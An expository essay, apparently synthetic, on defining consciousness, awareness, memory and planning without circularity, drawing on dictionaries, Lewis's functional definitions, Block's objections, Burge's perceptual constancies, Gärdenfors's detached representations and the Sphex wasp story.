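# Defining awareness, memory and planning without presupposing consciousness

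## Circular definitions and the words "conscious", "aware" and "experience"

Most people use the word "conscious" without trouble until someone asks what it means. They usually answer that consciousness is awareness. When asked what awareness is, they tend to say "experience" or "being conscious", which makes the definition circular. Some people add that a conscious being takes in its surroundings, or that it has a grasp of past and future, so that it can remember last summer and plan the next one.

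Taking in one's surroundings, remembering and planning are all things that a system does with information, so it may be possible to define them without mentioning consciousness. A fairly simple machine may then meet the definitions, however. Requiring experience, in the sense of how a headache feels to the person who has it, seems to exclude such a machine, but experience is hard to define without using a synonym.

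A definition is circular when only someone who already understands the word could understand the definition. Some dictionaries define *conscious* and *aware* by each other. Dictionary.com's entry for *conscious* begins "aware of one's own existence, sensations, thoughts, surroundings, etc.", and its entry for *aware* begins "having knowledge; conscious; cognizant". Merriam-Webster's adult entry for *aware* avoids this by defining it as having or showing "realization, perception, or knowledge", but its children's definition uses "conscious", and its children's definition of *conscious* is "aware of facts or feelings". The adult entries still form a longer circle. They define *consciousness* as the state of being aware, and a usage note explains "aware" by the inferences one draws "from what one experiences". One sense of *experience*, in turn, is "the conscious events that make up an individual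 life".

Defining consciousness as "knowledge" or "perception" avoids circularity, but both terms also cover cases that aren't conscious. A person in dreamless sleep still knows that six times four is twenty-four, and the philosophers Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, give subliminal perception as an example of perceiving without consciousness. Narrowing the terms to "conscious knowledge" or "conscious perception" would exclude such cases but make the definition circular again.

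The best-known complaint about these circular definitions comes from the British psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who wrote the entry for "consciousness" in a dictionary of psychology. He first gave a usual definition, "the having of perceptions, thoughts, and feelings; awareness", but then wrote that nobody can define the term except in words that are "unintelligible without a grasp of what consciousness means". The entry ends, "Nothing worth reading has been written on it." The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2024) dates the remark to 1989, the year she began teaching a course on consciousness at Bristol, and recalls that, apart from William James, there was indeed not much good science or philosophy on the subject. Sutherland's claim about definition is the more serious one, and the dictionaries do not establish it. They show that lexicographers use synonyms, which leaves open whether a different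 kind of definition would work.

### Why some circles do no harm

Circularity cannot be the whole objection to these definitions, because every complete dictionary is circular. If a finite dictionary defines all its words using only other words in it, the definitions must loop somewhere. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) treats a dictionary as a directed graph, in which each word is a point and an arrow runs from word *u* to word *v* whenever *u* occurs in the definition of *v*. A reader who already knows a set of words *U* can learn *v* from the dictionary if every word in the definition of *v* is either in *U* or learnable from *U* in the same way.

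Suppose some words form a circuit, with an arrow from each to the next and from the last back to the first, and the reader knows none of them. The reader can't learn any of them from the dictionary, because each one's definition uses another unknown word in the circuit. But if the reader knows at least one word in every circuit, the remaining unknown words contain no circuit, so at least one of them is defined entirely in known words. Learning that word makes another learnable, and so on until the reader knows every word in the dictionary. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that the smallest set of words sufficient for this is about 1 per cent of a dictionary.

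That 1 per cent has to be learned from outside the dictionary, most obviously by having a teacher point to things that are ochre and things that are not. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say "glee" can be taught in much the same way, by pointing to someone who looks and acts gleeful and has reason to be, and then to someone who does not. They mention Wittgenstein's worry that nobody could correct a learner's mistakes about a private feeling, and reply that people are good at inferring most such feelings from behaviour. Sutherland's complaint therefore applies to "ochre" as well as to "consciousness". Words alone cannot convey the colour to someone who has never seen it, but few people conclude from this that ochre is an elusive phenomenon.

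A definition by direct synonym is a circle of two words, so it helps only readers who already know one of them. The toy dictionary in *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) defines "good" as "not bad" and "bad" as "not good", and a learner can learn both words from one clear case of something bad.

A longer loop has the same defect and is more misleading, because each step feels like progress. It may also not be a real loop, because a word can change its sense along the way. *Self reference in word definitions* (Levary, Eckmann and colleagues, 2011) traced the loops among some 80,000 noun meanings and found that those of more than five steps mostly came from a slip between two senses of a word. One loop runs from "railcar" through "rails", "bar", "weapon", "instrument", "skill" and "train" back to "railcar", and it depends on confusing the train on a track with the verb "to train".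 The same slip is easy to make with "experience". Merriam-Webster lists five senses of the noun, and only one of them mentions anything conscious. Twenty years of teaching experience is experience in a different sense from the taste of coffee. The loop from consciousness to awareness to experience is real only if the speaker uses "experience" in the conscious sense throughout.

Circular definitions can be harmless when people learn the words together. The short loops that Levary and colleagues found mostly join ideas that depend on one another, such as "winner", "contestant" and "competition". A child who watches one race can pick up all three. The words in such loops also tend to have entered English at about the same time, which they take as a sign that the concepts developed together. "Aware", "experience" and "conscious" do not fit that pattern especially well. Merriam-Webster dates "aware"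 to before the twelfth century, "experience" to the fourteenth century and "conscious" to about 1600. These dates are weak evidence against their being interdependent, though, since an old word can become interdependent with a much newer one. "Cell", for example, was in use for several hundred years before the discovery of DNA linked the two ideas.

A circular definition is harmless when something outside the circle constrains it. *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* gives two examples. If "big dog" and "small dog" are defined only in terms of each other, any dog could be either. A statistical clustering method, by contrast, assigns each data point to the cluster whose parameters fit it best, and computes each cluster's parameters from the points in it. The two halves of this definition refer to each other, but the data constrain both, and the procedure can alternate between them until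 it settles.

The number of concepts in a circular definition also matters. The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson contrasted "reductive" analysis, which breaks each concept down into more basic ones, with "connective" analysis, which shows how concepts fit together. A contributor to AskPhilosophers explains that philosophers of Strawson's kind do not consider circularity in a wide sense a bad thing. This seems right for a circle that includes seeing, remembering, wanting and acting, because a reader can start from many of these concepts and learn something from each. But it does not justify a circle that contains only "consciousness", "awareness" and "experience". Rosenthal and Weisberg object to such a "closed circle of terms", all rough synonyms, because it cuts consciousness off from everything else that might help to explain it.

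### Four ways to define a word

Synonyms are only one means of definition. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, sets out four, and all but one of these illustrations are his:

- By component concepts: a rectangle is a flat, four-sided figure with right angles.
- By causal role: a heart is the organ that pumps blood.
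- By synonym: a couch is a sofa.
- By example: "furniture" means tables, chairs, desks, lamps and that sort of thing, and not doors, sinks or toys.

Any of the four kinds of definition can fail. A definition by components is circular if one of the components is the original idea under another name, as with "conscious perception". A definition by causal role has to describe the causes and effects in other terms, which takes some care when the effects of one mental state include other mental states. A definition by example needs no synonym, but it works only if the audience sees what the examples have in common. Different terms can also need different kinds of definition. Causal role might work for memory and planning but not for experience, which Schwitzgebel thinks can be defined only by example.

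### What people use "conscious" for

Before choosing a kind of definition, one has to know which use of "consciousness" is meant. According to the Open University's *Introducing consciousness*, the word at first meant awareness or knowledge, whether shared or private. In the seventeenth century philosophers narrowed it to a person's inner awareness of their own mental states, which is how John Locke defined it. The older uses survived. In *Consciousness*, the psychologist Natsoulas (1978) discussed seven definitions from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, beginning with joint or mutual knowledge. Four present-day uses matter most here.

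When a nurse asks whether a patient is conscious yet, the nurse wants to know whether the patient is awake. The practical test in the *consciousness* entry of Taber's, a medical reference, is stricter because the person must also be alert and know who they are, where they are and what the date is.

People are also conscious *of* things, such as a wasp in the room. According to Rosenthal and Weisberg, a person can be conscious of the wasp in two ways, by sensing it or by having the thought that it is there, perhaps because it flew behind the curtain a moment ago.

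Being aware of oneself is a stronger condition, but how much stronger depends on how it is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) points out that many animals and even young children may fail if it requires an explicit concept of oneself, but a wide range of creatures without language may pass if a rudimentary form is enough. Sutherland thought it was a mistake to equate consciousness with self-awareness, since awareness of the external world is enough for consciousness.

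"Conscious" can also mean having experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1974 that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. A bat finds its way by echolocation, and on Nagel's view there is something it is like for the bat to do this, even if no human can imagine what.

In ordinary cases, one of these uses can apply without another. A dreamer is asleep and may still feel terror. Rosenthal and Weisberg suggest that lizards and frogs might be awake and responsive although none of their mental states is ever conscious. Nobody has shown that frogs are like this, but the suggestion makes sense, so the step from "it is awake" to "it has experiences" needs an argument. Dictionaries can define "conscious" and "aware" as synonyms with little trouble when the words mean being awake or noticing a wasp, because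 public behaviour helps fix those meanings: the patient answers, the hand pulls back. The circularity becomes a problem when the question is about experience, because people disagree about what the usual public evidence shows.

### Critch's interviews

*Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes an informal attempt to find out how much people differ in what they mean by "conscious". Between 2008 and 2018, Critch talked to people interested in the subject, mostly academics in cognitive science, AI or mathematics, usually for one to three hours each. He began by asking "Are you conscious?" and set aside the three or so who said no or did not know. When he asked the rest how they could tell, they replied that they just could. He then asked them to attend to what they had found and describe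 it. He refused synonyms such as "awareness" or "experience" and asked which moving parts or subprocesses they noticed, in enough detail to help him check, in principle with a program, whether another mind or an object had them. He wanted a description close to components or causal role, and often had to refuse two to five answers before he got one.

Critch remembers seventeen answers from roughly thirty conversations about what people mean by "consciousness", and no more than about three people gave any one of them. About three named introspection, in which one part of the mind looks at another, and about three named a sense that life has a purpose. Others described the feeling of being awake, pleasure and pain, awareness of awareness, the sense of where one's limbs are, or the memory of having stored a memory. One person described the sense of balance that people lose when dizzy. When Critch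 told people what others had said, more than four in five seemed surprised. Nearly everyone he spoke to valued whatever they had described, and he concludes that people apply the word "consciousness" to whichever inner process they value for its own sake.

Critch acknowledges that he took few notes, that nobody else observed the conversations, and that he is reporting the results from memory. He no longer knows who gave which answer, and he suspects that he remembers an answer better if more than one person gave it. If so, the answers were more varied than his list shows. He is mainly confident that people have many different mental processes in mind and do not realise it.

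Readers of the post disputed even that. They argued that the words Critch banned are the shortest and least theoretical means people have of pointing at what they mean. If people have to describe parts and processes instead, they will make up theories, which naturally differ. Thirty people asked to describe a refrigerator this way would also give very different accounts, the readers argued, though all thirty would mean the same appliance. Critch replied that the answers could have converged and did not, and that they were coherent and seemed to match processes that really go on in the brain. But this doesn't answer the refrigerator objection, because one person might describe the compressor and another the light inside the door, both coherently and correctly.

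The objection is persuasive for a good part of the list. Whoever offered the sense of balance as the meaning of the word was probably naming the most vivid thing they found when they looked inward. The objection works less well for being awake and for introspection, which dictionaries list as separate uses, and a dreamer may count as conscious in one sense but not the other. A fairer test would be to let people keep their synonyms and ask them to sort cases such as a nightmare, a patient under anaesthetic, a toothache and the growth of a fingernail. Sorting the cases alike while disagreeing about structure would favour the objectors, while sorting them differently would favour Critch, whose interviews did not include the question.

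## Defining several mental words at once by their causal roles

Words such as "believe", "remember" and "plan" seem well suited to definition by causal role, which philosophers call functional definition. The obvious causes and effects are the publicly observable ones, namely what reaches a person's senses and what the person then does. In the middle of the twentieth century, the logical behaviourists tried to define mental words by these alone. They held that a statement about someone's mental state means the same as a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), "Amelia is thirsty" means roughly that Amelia will tend to drink water if someone offers her some.

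### The behaviourist circle

Beliefs are harder to treat this way. Suppose "Gene believes that it is going to rain" means that Gene is disposed to take an umbrella when he goes out. If Gene likes singing in the rain, he may believe that it is going to rain and still leave the umbrella at home. A behaviourist could add "if he wants to stay dry", but "wants" is a mental word too. If wanting to stay dry is then defined as the disposition to take an umbrella when one believes that it is going to rain, each definition depends on the other.

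The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach published this objection in 1957. In *Perceiving*, Chisholm tested it on expectation, the attitude he thought most likely to be definable in terms of behaviour, and found that each repair to the definition brings in another mental word. Perhaps "Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes" means that Jones is in a bodily state that meeting her there would satisfy, or that failing to meet her would upset. But Jones may meet his aunt and take her for someone else, so the definition has to mention what he *takes* her to be. He may meet her at the railway station while thinking that he is at the bus terminal, and be surprised, so it has to mention what he *believes* about the place. If he drops in briefly and isn't concerned about her, missing her won't upset him, so it has to say that he is *looking for*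 her. Even then, a stronger desire may distract him.

Some mental terms are easy to miss in a definition because they sound behavioural. Chisholm counted "ready for" and "behave appropriately to" among them. A person can be ready for a burglar who doesn't exist, but sitting in a tub requires a real tub. He allowed that some simple expectancies of infants and animals might be definable without mental terms.

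*Ryle's Behaviorism* (Place, 1999) quotes another of Geach's complaints. A physicist would be impatient if told that magnetised iron differs from ordinary iron only in what it would do under certain conditions, because there must be some actual difference in the iron. Place thinks this is unfair to Gilbert Ryle, the leading behaviourist among philosophers, because Ryle was explaining what words mean, not why things behave as they do. Still, the way out of the circle turned out to depend on mentioning the inner difference.

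### Lewis's method

The philosopher David Lewis set out a general way of defining new terms in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and applied it to mental words in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). The later paper opens with a detective telling people in a drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room seventeen minutes later, and so on. The listeners have never heard these three names before, but they can follow the story because they know all the other words in it. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum.

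Little would change if the detective began "There are three people such that..." and told the same story. This device comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who observed that if we replace a scientific theory's new terms with variables in this way, we can still draw every conclusion the theory supported that can be stated without those terms.

Lewis treated mental words like the names in the detective's story. His method has four steps:

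1. Write down the platitudes that link mental states to what reaches the senses, to bodily movements and to one another.
2. Replace each mental word with a variable, using the same variable for the same word throughout.
3. State that there are states that stand in those relations.
4. Define each mental word as the state that fills its place in the pattern.

The remaining words can be of any kind, as long as the reader already understands them. Lewis considered it a myth that some prehistoric genius introduced "pain" and "belief" as terms of a theory, but he called it a good myth if the words now mean what they would mean if it were true.

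### A worked example

Take three states of a person S: seeing rain, remembering that the umbrella is in the hall, and planning to fetch it. A small theory of them might consist of these platitudes:

- Rain falling in front of S's open eyes tends to make S see rain.
- The umbrella's standing in the hall in front of S's open eyes tends to make S remember that it is there, and S goes on remembering after leaving the hall.
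- Seeing rain and remembering that the umbrella is in the hall together tend to make S plan to fetch it.
- Planning to fetch it tends to make S's legs carry S to the hall and S's hand close on the umbrella.

With the mental words removed, the theory is that there are three states related as follows. Rain in front of S's open eyes tends to cause the first. The umbrella standing in the hall in front of S's open eyes tends to cause the second, which outlasts that event. The first and second together tend to cause the third, which tends to make S's legs carry S to the hall and S's hand close on the umbrella.

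To write this as a formula, let R be the rain in front of S's open eyes, U the umbrella's standing in the hall in front of them, and F the movement of legs and hand. Let "⇒" mean "tends to cause". The pattern is then

T(x, y, z) = (R ⇒ x) & (U ⇒ y) & (y outlasts U) & (x and y together ⇒ z) & (z ⇒ F)

and the claim that some three states fit it is

∃x ∃y ∃z T(x, y, z)

where "∃x" means "there is a state x such that". The three definitions follow, with "↔" for "if and only if":

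S sees rain ↔ ∃x ∃y ∃z [T(x, y, z) & S is in x]

S remembers that the umbrella is in the hall ↔ ∃x ∃y ∃z [T(x, y, z) & S is in y]

S plans to fetch the umbrella ↔ ∃x ∃y ∃z [T(x, y, z) & S is in z]

When the definitions are written out in full, their right-hand sides refer to rain, eyes, an umbrella, a hall, legs, a hand, causing, outlasting and being in a state. They don't contain "see", "remember", "plan" or any other mental word. Someone who had never met those three words could therefore understand each definition without first reading the other two.

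The three words still depend on one another, much as the unknowns do in the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2. Neither equation alone determines x, but together they give x = 6 and y = 4. For the mental words, the inputs and outputs serve as the known numbers 10 and 2 do here, and as the data did in the clustering example.

The small theory needs another variable to account for Gene, who enjoys getting wet. Seeing rain and remembering his umbrella don't lead him to plan to fetch it, so he doesn't fit the pattern, and by the definition above he doesn't even see the rain. We can fix this by adding a fourth state *w*, wanting to stay dry, with causes and effects of its own, and saying that *x*, *y* and *w* together tend to cause *z*. Gene can then be in *x* and *y* without being in *z*, because he isn't in *w*. This repair requires only another variable, whereas the behaviourist could not make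 it without using a mental word.

Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists could use this method, but they would have to let the variables stand for whatever in a person underlies a disposition, as a glass's molecular structure underlies its fragility. If Schlosser is right, the method avoids circularity by mentioning inner states without saying what they are, which behaviourists had not allowed themselves to do.

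Lewis also required that exactly one set of states fit the pattern. If two states fill a place, there is no such thing as *the* state that fills it, and *How to Define Theoretical Terms* treats the words of such a theory as naming nothing. The umbrella theory fails this test because rain causes activity in the retina and then further activity in the brain, and either could count as *x*. Another platitude would help, for instance that someone who has seen rain can still report it a minute after closing their eyes, when the retina has settled. But adding platitudes makes it more likely that no set of states fits the theory, even as it makes it less likely that several do.

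The pattern might also be too easy to fit, since any large enough collection of things stands in relations of almost any shape. In 1967 the philosopher John Winnie offered a proof that scientific theories always have more than one realization. Lewis replied that Winnie had let some of the old words change their meaning when applied to the new entities. In the umbrella theory, "cause" must mean the same thing between *x* and *z* as it does between rain and a wet pavement, which rules out most arbitrary patterns.

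Beliefs about one's own mental states are harder to define this way. Suppose pain tends to cause the belief that one is in pain. With variables, this becomes a state *x* that tends to cause a state *y*, where *y* is a belief *about x*. The philosopher George Bealer argued in 1997 that the definition fails whether *y* is about the role that *x* fills or about the brain state that happens to fill it. The role includes causing *y*, so the definition of *y* would mention *y*. A belief about the brain state would be about the wrong thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several attempts at a non-circular version, which Bealer did not accept. The umbrella example avoids the dispute because none of its states is about another mental state.

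### Mental words hidden in the inputs and outputs

The definitions are free of mental words only if the descriptions of inputs and outputs are. Writing "S notices the rain" for R would bring in a mental word, and so would "S fetches the umbrella" for F, because fetching something means moving it on purpose. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong, who defended a similar definition in 1968, warned against this. *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) quotes him as saying that "behaviour" must mean merely physical behaviour, because behaviour in the fuller sense already implies a mind and would make the account circular. Even "umbrella" brings in the maker's purpose, because an umbrella is a thing people make to keep off rain. A strict version would describe a folding canopy of waterproof cloth on a stick.

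Colour words raise the same problem. One might define the sensation of red as the state that red things tend to cause in good light, and red as the property that tends to cause that sensation. Lewis thought both definitions could be correct, even though nobody could learn both words from them, and asked "but so what?" His reply is fair if the aim is to say something true about red. For a reader who knows neither word, the definition of the sensation should specify the input as light of a certain wavelength.

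Ned Block, an American philosopher, thinks that purely physical descriptions of inputs and outputs end up either too specific or too general. A definition that mentions arms and legs excludes snakes, and also imaginable creatures that communicate by magnetic fields. If outputs are instead labeled just "output 1" or "output 2", the definition includes far too much. Block imagines a rich man who takes over Bolivia's financial system and arranges it so that its credits, debits and internal states are related exactly as his own inputs, outputs and mental states are. By that definition, Bolivia's economy would have a mind, which Block takes to be plainly false. He offers this as a burden-of-proof argument, since nobody has yet produced a description that avoids both faults.

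A middle course seems possible for a definition as limited as the umbrella one. F could be the umbrella's arrival where S is, whatever moves it there. A dog that carries the umbrella in its mouth would then qualify, and so would the badly burned patient in another of Block's examples, who communicates in Morse code through a recording of brain waves, if the message gets a nurse to bring the umbrella. This does not answer Block in general, since he wants one description that covers every possible mind, but finding out whether a certain animal remembers where an object is doesn't require a description that broad.

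### Whose platitudes?

The definitions also depend on which claims go into the theory at the first step. Lewis admitted only common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, because he held that the meanings of ordinary words are themselves common knowledge. He required only that most of these platitudes hold, so a few can be false. If "most" means at least four of the five clauses in the umbrella formula, any one of them may fail.

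However, counting clauses gives them all equal weight. If the failing clause is "y outlasts U", S can count as remembering the umbrella even though the state disappears as soon as the umbrella is out of sight. Lewis's method allows a clause to be made compulsory, and for memory this one surely should be, but the method gives no rule for deciding which clauses are compulsory. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, calls this the main puzzle about such definitions, since nothing seems to decide which assumptions contribute to them.

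The choice of which platitudes about memory are compulsory can settle whether an animal remembers before anyone has observed it. For example, people who remember where something is can usually say where it is. A bird that returns to its buried food doesn't count as remembering if that platitude is compulsory, however accurately it digs, but it may count if the platitude is optional.

Many philosophers would take the theory from science instead. A psychologist might posit a memory trace that decays over time, and faster under stress, and then count anything that behaves this way as a trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a scientific theory can separate states that common sense runs together, such as depression and listlessness, and can drop states for which there is no evidence, such as hysteria. But a detailed theory of human memory may exclude creatures whose memory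 differs in the details. And if the theory departs far enough from what people ordinarily believe about remembering, it may no longer be a theory of remembering.

Neither choice makes the definitions circular again. Two people can start from different lists, produce two definitions free of mental words, and disagree about whether the bird remembers. Their disagreement is then partly about what "remember" should mean, and they can find this out only if both have stated their lists.

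### When a simple program fits the formula

A robot running a few lines of code can satisfy the umbrella definitions. It has a camera, three switches, and wheels and a gripper in place of legs and a hand. The first switch turns on when the camera registers rain. The second turns on when the camera registers the umbrella in the hall, and stays on. The third turns on when the other two are on, and starts a routine that drives the robot to the hall and closes the gripper. The switches fill the places of *x*, *y* and *z*, so by the definitions the robot sees rain, remembers where the umbrella is and plans to fetch it.

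Block makes the same point about pain, with a theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. In its ordinary wording, the theory is true only of creatures that feel pain, because it contains the word "pain". Once a variable replaces that word, a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape recording of "ouch" can fit the theory too. Functionalism, the view that mental states are nothing more than their roles, holds that some better theory would lose nothing if the word were replaced in this way.

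That claim could hold for some mental words and fail for others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) suggests that if the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, then anything with that function counts as memory, just as anything that traps or kills mice might count as a mousetrap. On that account the robot's second switch is a memory, and calling it one isn't odd, but few people would as readily say that the tape recorder is in pain.

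Anyone who finds the three-switch robot too simple to remember or plan can add more platitudes about memory and planning to the theory. A person who remembers that the umbrella is in the hall can also use that fact to lend it to a guest, and will look elsewhere after seeing a friend carry it off. A person who plans to fetch it will go round by the garden if the hall door is locked, and will drop the plan if the rain stops. Each addition brings more variables and more links between them, and the robot soon fails to satisfy the theory. A longer program may still satisfy it, because one can program a finite list of rules for moving from state to state. Adding platitudes can therefore raise the standard as high as anyone likes without excluding all programs. To exclude them all, one would need a condition that isn't a causal role, and the usual candidate is experience.

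## What counts as ordinary stimulus processing

Stimulus processing, as defined here, is turning a sensory input into an output or a change of internal state. The definition doesn't assume that the system feels anything. Most people would say that the robot with three switches only processes stimuli. They say the same of automatic doors, and some say it of insects, but they rarely explain what "only" rules out. Human eyes and brains process stimuli too, so the contrast has to be between ordinary processing and processing with some further feature.

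### Input, state and output

In the simplest case, the present input alone fixes the output. A doorbell rings while someone presses the button and is silent otherwise. If *i* is the input and *o* the output, then

o = f(i)

and the same input gives the same output whatever happened before.

Other systems also store a value, *s*. The output then depends on both the input and the stored value, and so does the value that the system stores next:

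o = f(i, s)

new s = g(i, s)

A simple thermostat might switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and otherwise leave it as it is. If the temperature is 22 degrees, then 20, 18, 20 and 22 again, the heating will be off, off, on, on and off. It is off the first time the temperature is 20 degrees and on the second, which no fixed mapping from temperature to output could produce. The thermostat must therefore store something, but it only needs one bit of memory to record whether the heating is on or off. That bit carries a little information about the past, because if the heating is on at 20 degrees, the room has been below 19 more recently than above 21.

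With *n* such bits, a system can be in 2ⁿ different states. Ten bits allow 1,024 states, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. More states allow much more elaborate behaviour, but the two equations stay the same. Every computer program fits them, and they could also describe a brain, with an enormous *s*. Saying that something has "only inputs, states and outputs" therefore doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a person.

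Some definitions of mental representation don't distinguish them either. In *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors (1995) quotes one that defines representations as whatever allows "past experience to affect later behavior", but he finds it too liberal. The thermostat's bit would qualify, at least if a cold spell counts as its past experience.

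### The capacity to be wrong

One way to raise the standard is to require that a system can misrepresent things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, many philosophers think a state represents something only if it could be mistaken. A tree's rings indicate its age, for example, but a tree that grows two rings in one year hasn't made a mistake.

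The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain what a mistake requires, an idea Feser (2010) illustrates with a faulty doorbell. If the bell rings with nobody at the door, people still take the ring to mean that someone is pressing the button, because the bell's function is to signal this. The bell has this function only because people gave it one. Dretske looked for functions that nobody had to assign, and suggested that they come from biological needs.

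His example was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field points downwards as well as north, so a bacterium that follows it swims down, away from surface water with enough oxygen to kill it. A bar magnet can lead the bacterium up into that water. One could say that the bacterium was then wrong about where the safe water was, or that its magnets indicate the direction of the local magnetic field and did so correctly.

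Wilkin concludes that a bacterium is too simple to represent anything in Dretske's sense, but that most animals can, because even very simple ones have some capacity to adapt. The philosopher Ruth Millikan ties the function to what the organism needs, in this case water with little oxygen, so on her account the bacterium does misrepresent.

A thermostat can be wrong in the same way as the doorbell. If someone puts a lamp under it, the sensor may reach 22 degrees while the room is at 17, and the heating stays off. Dretske's appeal to natural functions would exclude the thermostat, since its function comes from its makers. That seems a strange reason to deny that something is aware, because the origin of a device's function makes no difference to what the device now does.

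This appeal may also exclude a conscious being. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him. If functions come only from evolution or learning, the duplicate has none at first, so it can't be mistaken about anything. Many people would still expect it to feel pain if it stubbed its toe.

### Constancies

The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks biological function is the wrong basis for defining error. He says in an interview (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*) that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Origins of Objectivity*, his main book on the subject, gives one of his examples. An animal's predator detector might go off too often, and the false alarms might help the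 animal survive by making it stronger and more agile. The alarms would then be inaccurate but biologically useful. A defender of functions could answer that the detector's function is still to pick out predators and that the exercise is a side benefit, but Burge's distinction between accuracy and usefulness still seems right.

Burge separates perception from the mere registration of information. Roughly, a state registers something if it is statistically correlated with it. Often the state also depends causally on that thing, and the correlation may serve a biological function. *Tradução do original "Origins of Perception"* (Barcellos, 2026), a Portuguese translation of a Burge lecture, includes the examples of plants' sensitivity to light and water pumps' sensitivity to water level. One can call such states accurate or inaccurate, but Burge thinks this adds nothing to the explanation. For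 example, the temperature of a thermostat's sensor and the bit it stores already explain everything the thermostat does.

On Burge's account, perception has to deal with a problem that registration leaves unsolved, because different things can send the same light to the eye. Suppose a white sheet of paper reflects 80 per cent of the light that falls on it and a grey sheet reflects 20 per cent. If 100 units of light fall on the white sheet, in the shade, and 400 on the grey one, in the sun, each sends 80 units towards the eye. To see the first as white and the second as grey, the visual system has to allow for the lighting. Burge calls such capacities perceptual constancies. They let an animal represent a colour, shape or size as the same even when the stimulation of its senses varies greatly. He argues that scientists can't explain how such a system works, or when it produces illusions, without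 mentioning what it gets right and wrong.

Burge (2014) writes in *Perception* that the simplest animals known to have constancies are certain arthropods. He cites evidence that some of a bumblebee's colour constancy arises in the retina, with almost no processing. A digital camera with automatic white balance also corrects for the colour of the light. Burge counts a perception as a state of the whole animal, which uses it to eat, find its way and flee, so he has a reason to exclude the camera. It is harder to exclude a robot that uses the camera to find its red charging station by lamplight and by daylight. Plants are also hard to exclude, because a plant's internal clock keeps to roughly 24 hours across a range of temperatures and can be wrong about the time of day if someone flies the plant to another continent.

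Newborn babies seem to meet this standard, since the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports constancy across changes in distance or angle even in infants with little visual experience. Pain is a better counterexample, because Burge himself says that pains and tickles are not in themselves accurate or inaccurate. An animal that felt pain but had no constancies would therefore be conscious without perceiving anything.

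Burge can accept this result, because he holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for perception. *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered* defends the opposing hypothesis that anything sufficient for genuine perception by an individual is also sufficient for perceptual consciousness. The dispute is largely about people who respond to stimuli they deny seeing.

### Representing what is absent

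Gärdenfors instead distinguishes cued from detached representations. A cued representation stands for something in the present situation, or was at least triggered by something in a recent one. A detached representation doesn't depend on the present situation or a recent trigger.

Gärdenfors compares a snake with a cat. The snake strikes at a mouse by sight or by sensing heat, follows it by smell, and finds its head by touch. Even if the mouse dies in front of the snake's eyes, the snake follows the scent trail to find it. Gärdenfors doubts that the snake represents the mouse at all, because each sense controls one stage of the hunt and the senses don't share information. The cat combines its senses and will wait outside a hole for a mouse it can no longer see, but its representation of the mouse is still cued. In his example of a detached representation, a chimpanzee leaves a termite hill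 before the stick it needs exists, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves, and comes back to fish for termites with it.

Gärdenfors says that detachment comes in degrees and that he can't draw a sharp line. Some jumping spiders take a roundabout route to their prey and lose sight of it on the way. The spider saw its prey a moment ago, so by his definition its representation is cued, but the definition doesn't specify how long a situation counts as recent.

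A robot vacuum cleaner can have a detached representation. When its timer starts it in the hall, it works out a route to the kitchen from a stored map, although its sensors have recently picked up nothing about the kitchen. One of Gärdenfors's tests for such a map in animals is whether they take a shortcut once an obstacle has gone. The vacuum cleaner can also pass this test if its program updates the map and looks for the shortest route.

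A newborn baby may have no detached representations, but few people would conclude that it can't feel hungry. In a related paper, Gärdenfors matches cued representations to "immediate" consciousness and detached representations to "displaced" consciousness. If he is right, gaining the ability to represent absent things changes what a creature is conscious of, and a creature without that ability may still be conscious.

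### The wasp that repeats itself

Flexible behaviour is perhaps the most popular sign of something more than stimulus processing, and the standard example of inflexible behaviour is the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the usual story, the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow to feed her young, leaves it at the entrance, and goes in to inspect the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She repeats this each time the experimenter moves the cricket, up to forty times, and never pulls it straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for some thirty years.

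*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions by one wasp, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony began dragging the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on a related wasp on three days, and she pulled her prey in after four, four and seven removals. A popular biology book of 1931 told both Fabre's story and the Peckhams' in a single paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who listed that book among his references, retold only Fabre's story in 1963, without naming him. Philosophers and cognitive scientists then quoted Wooldridge.

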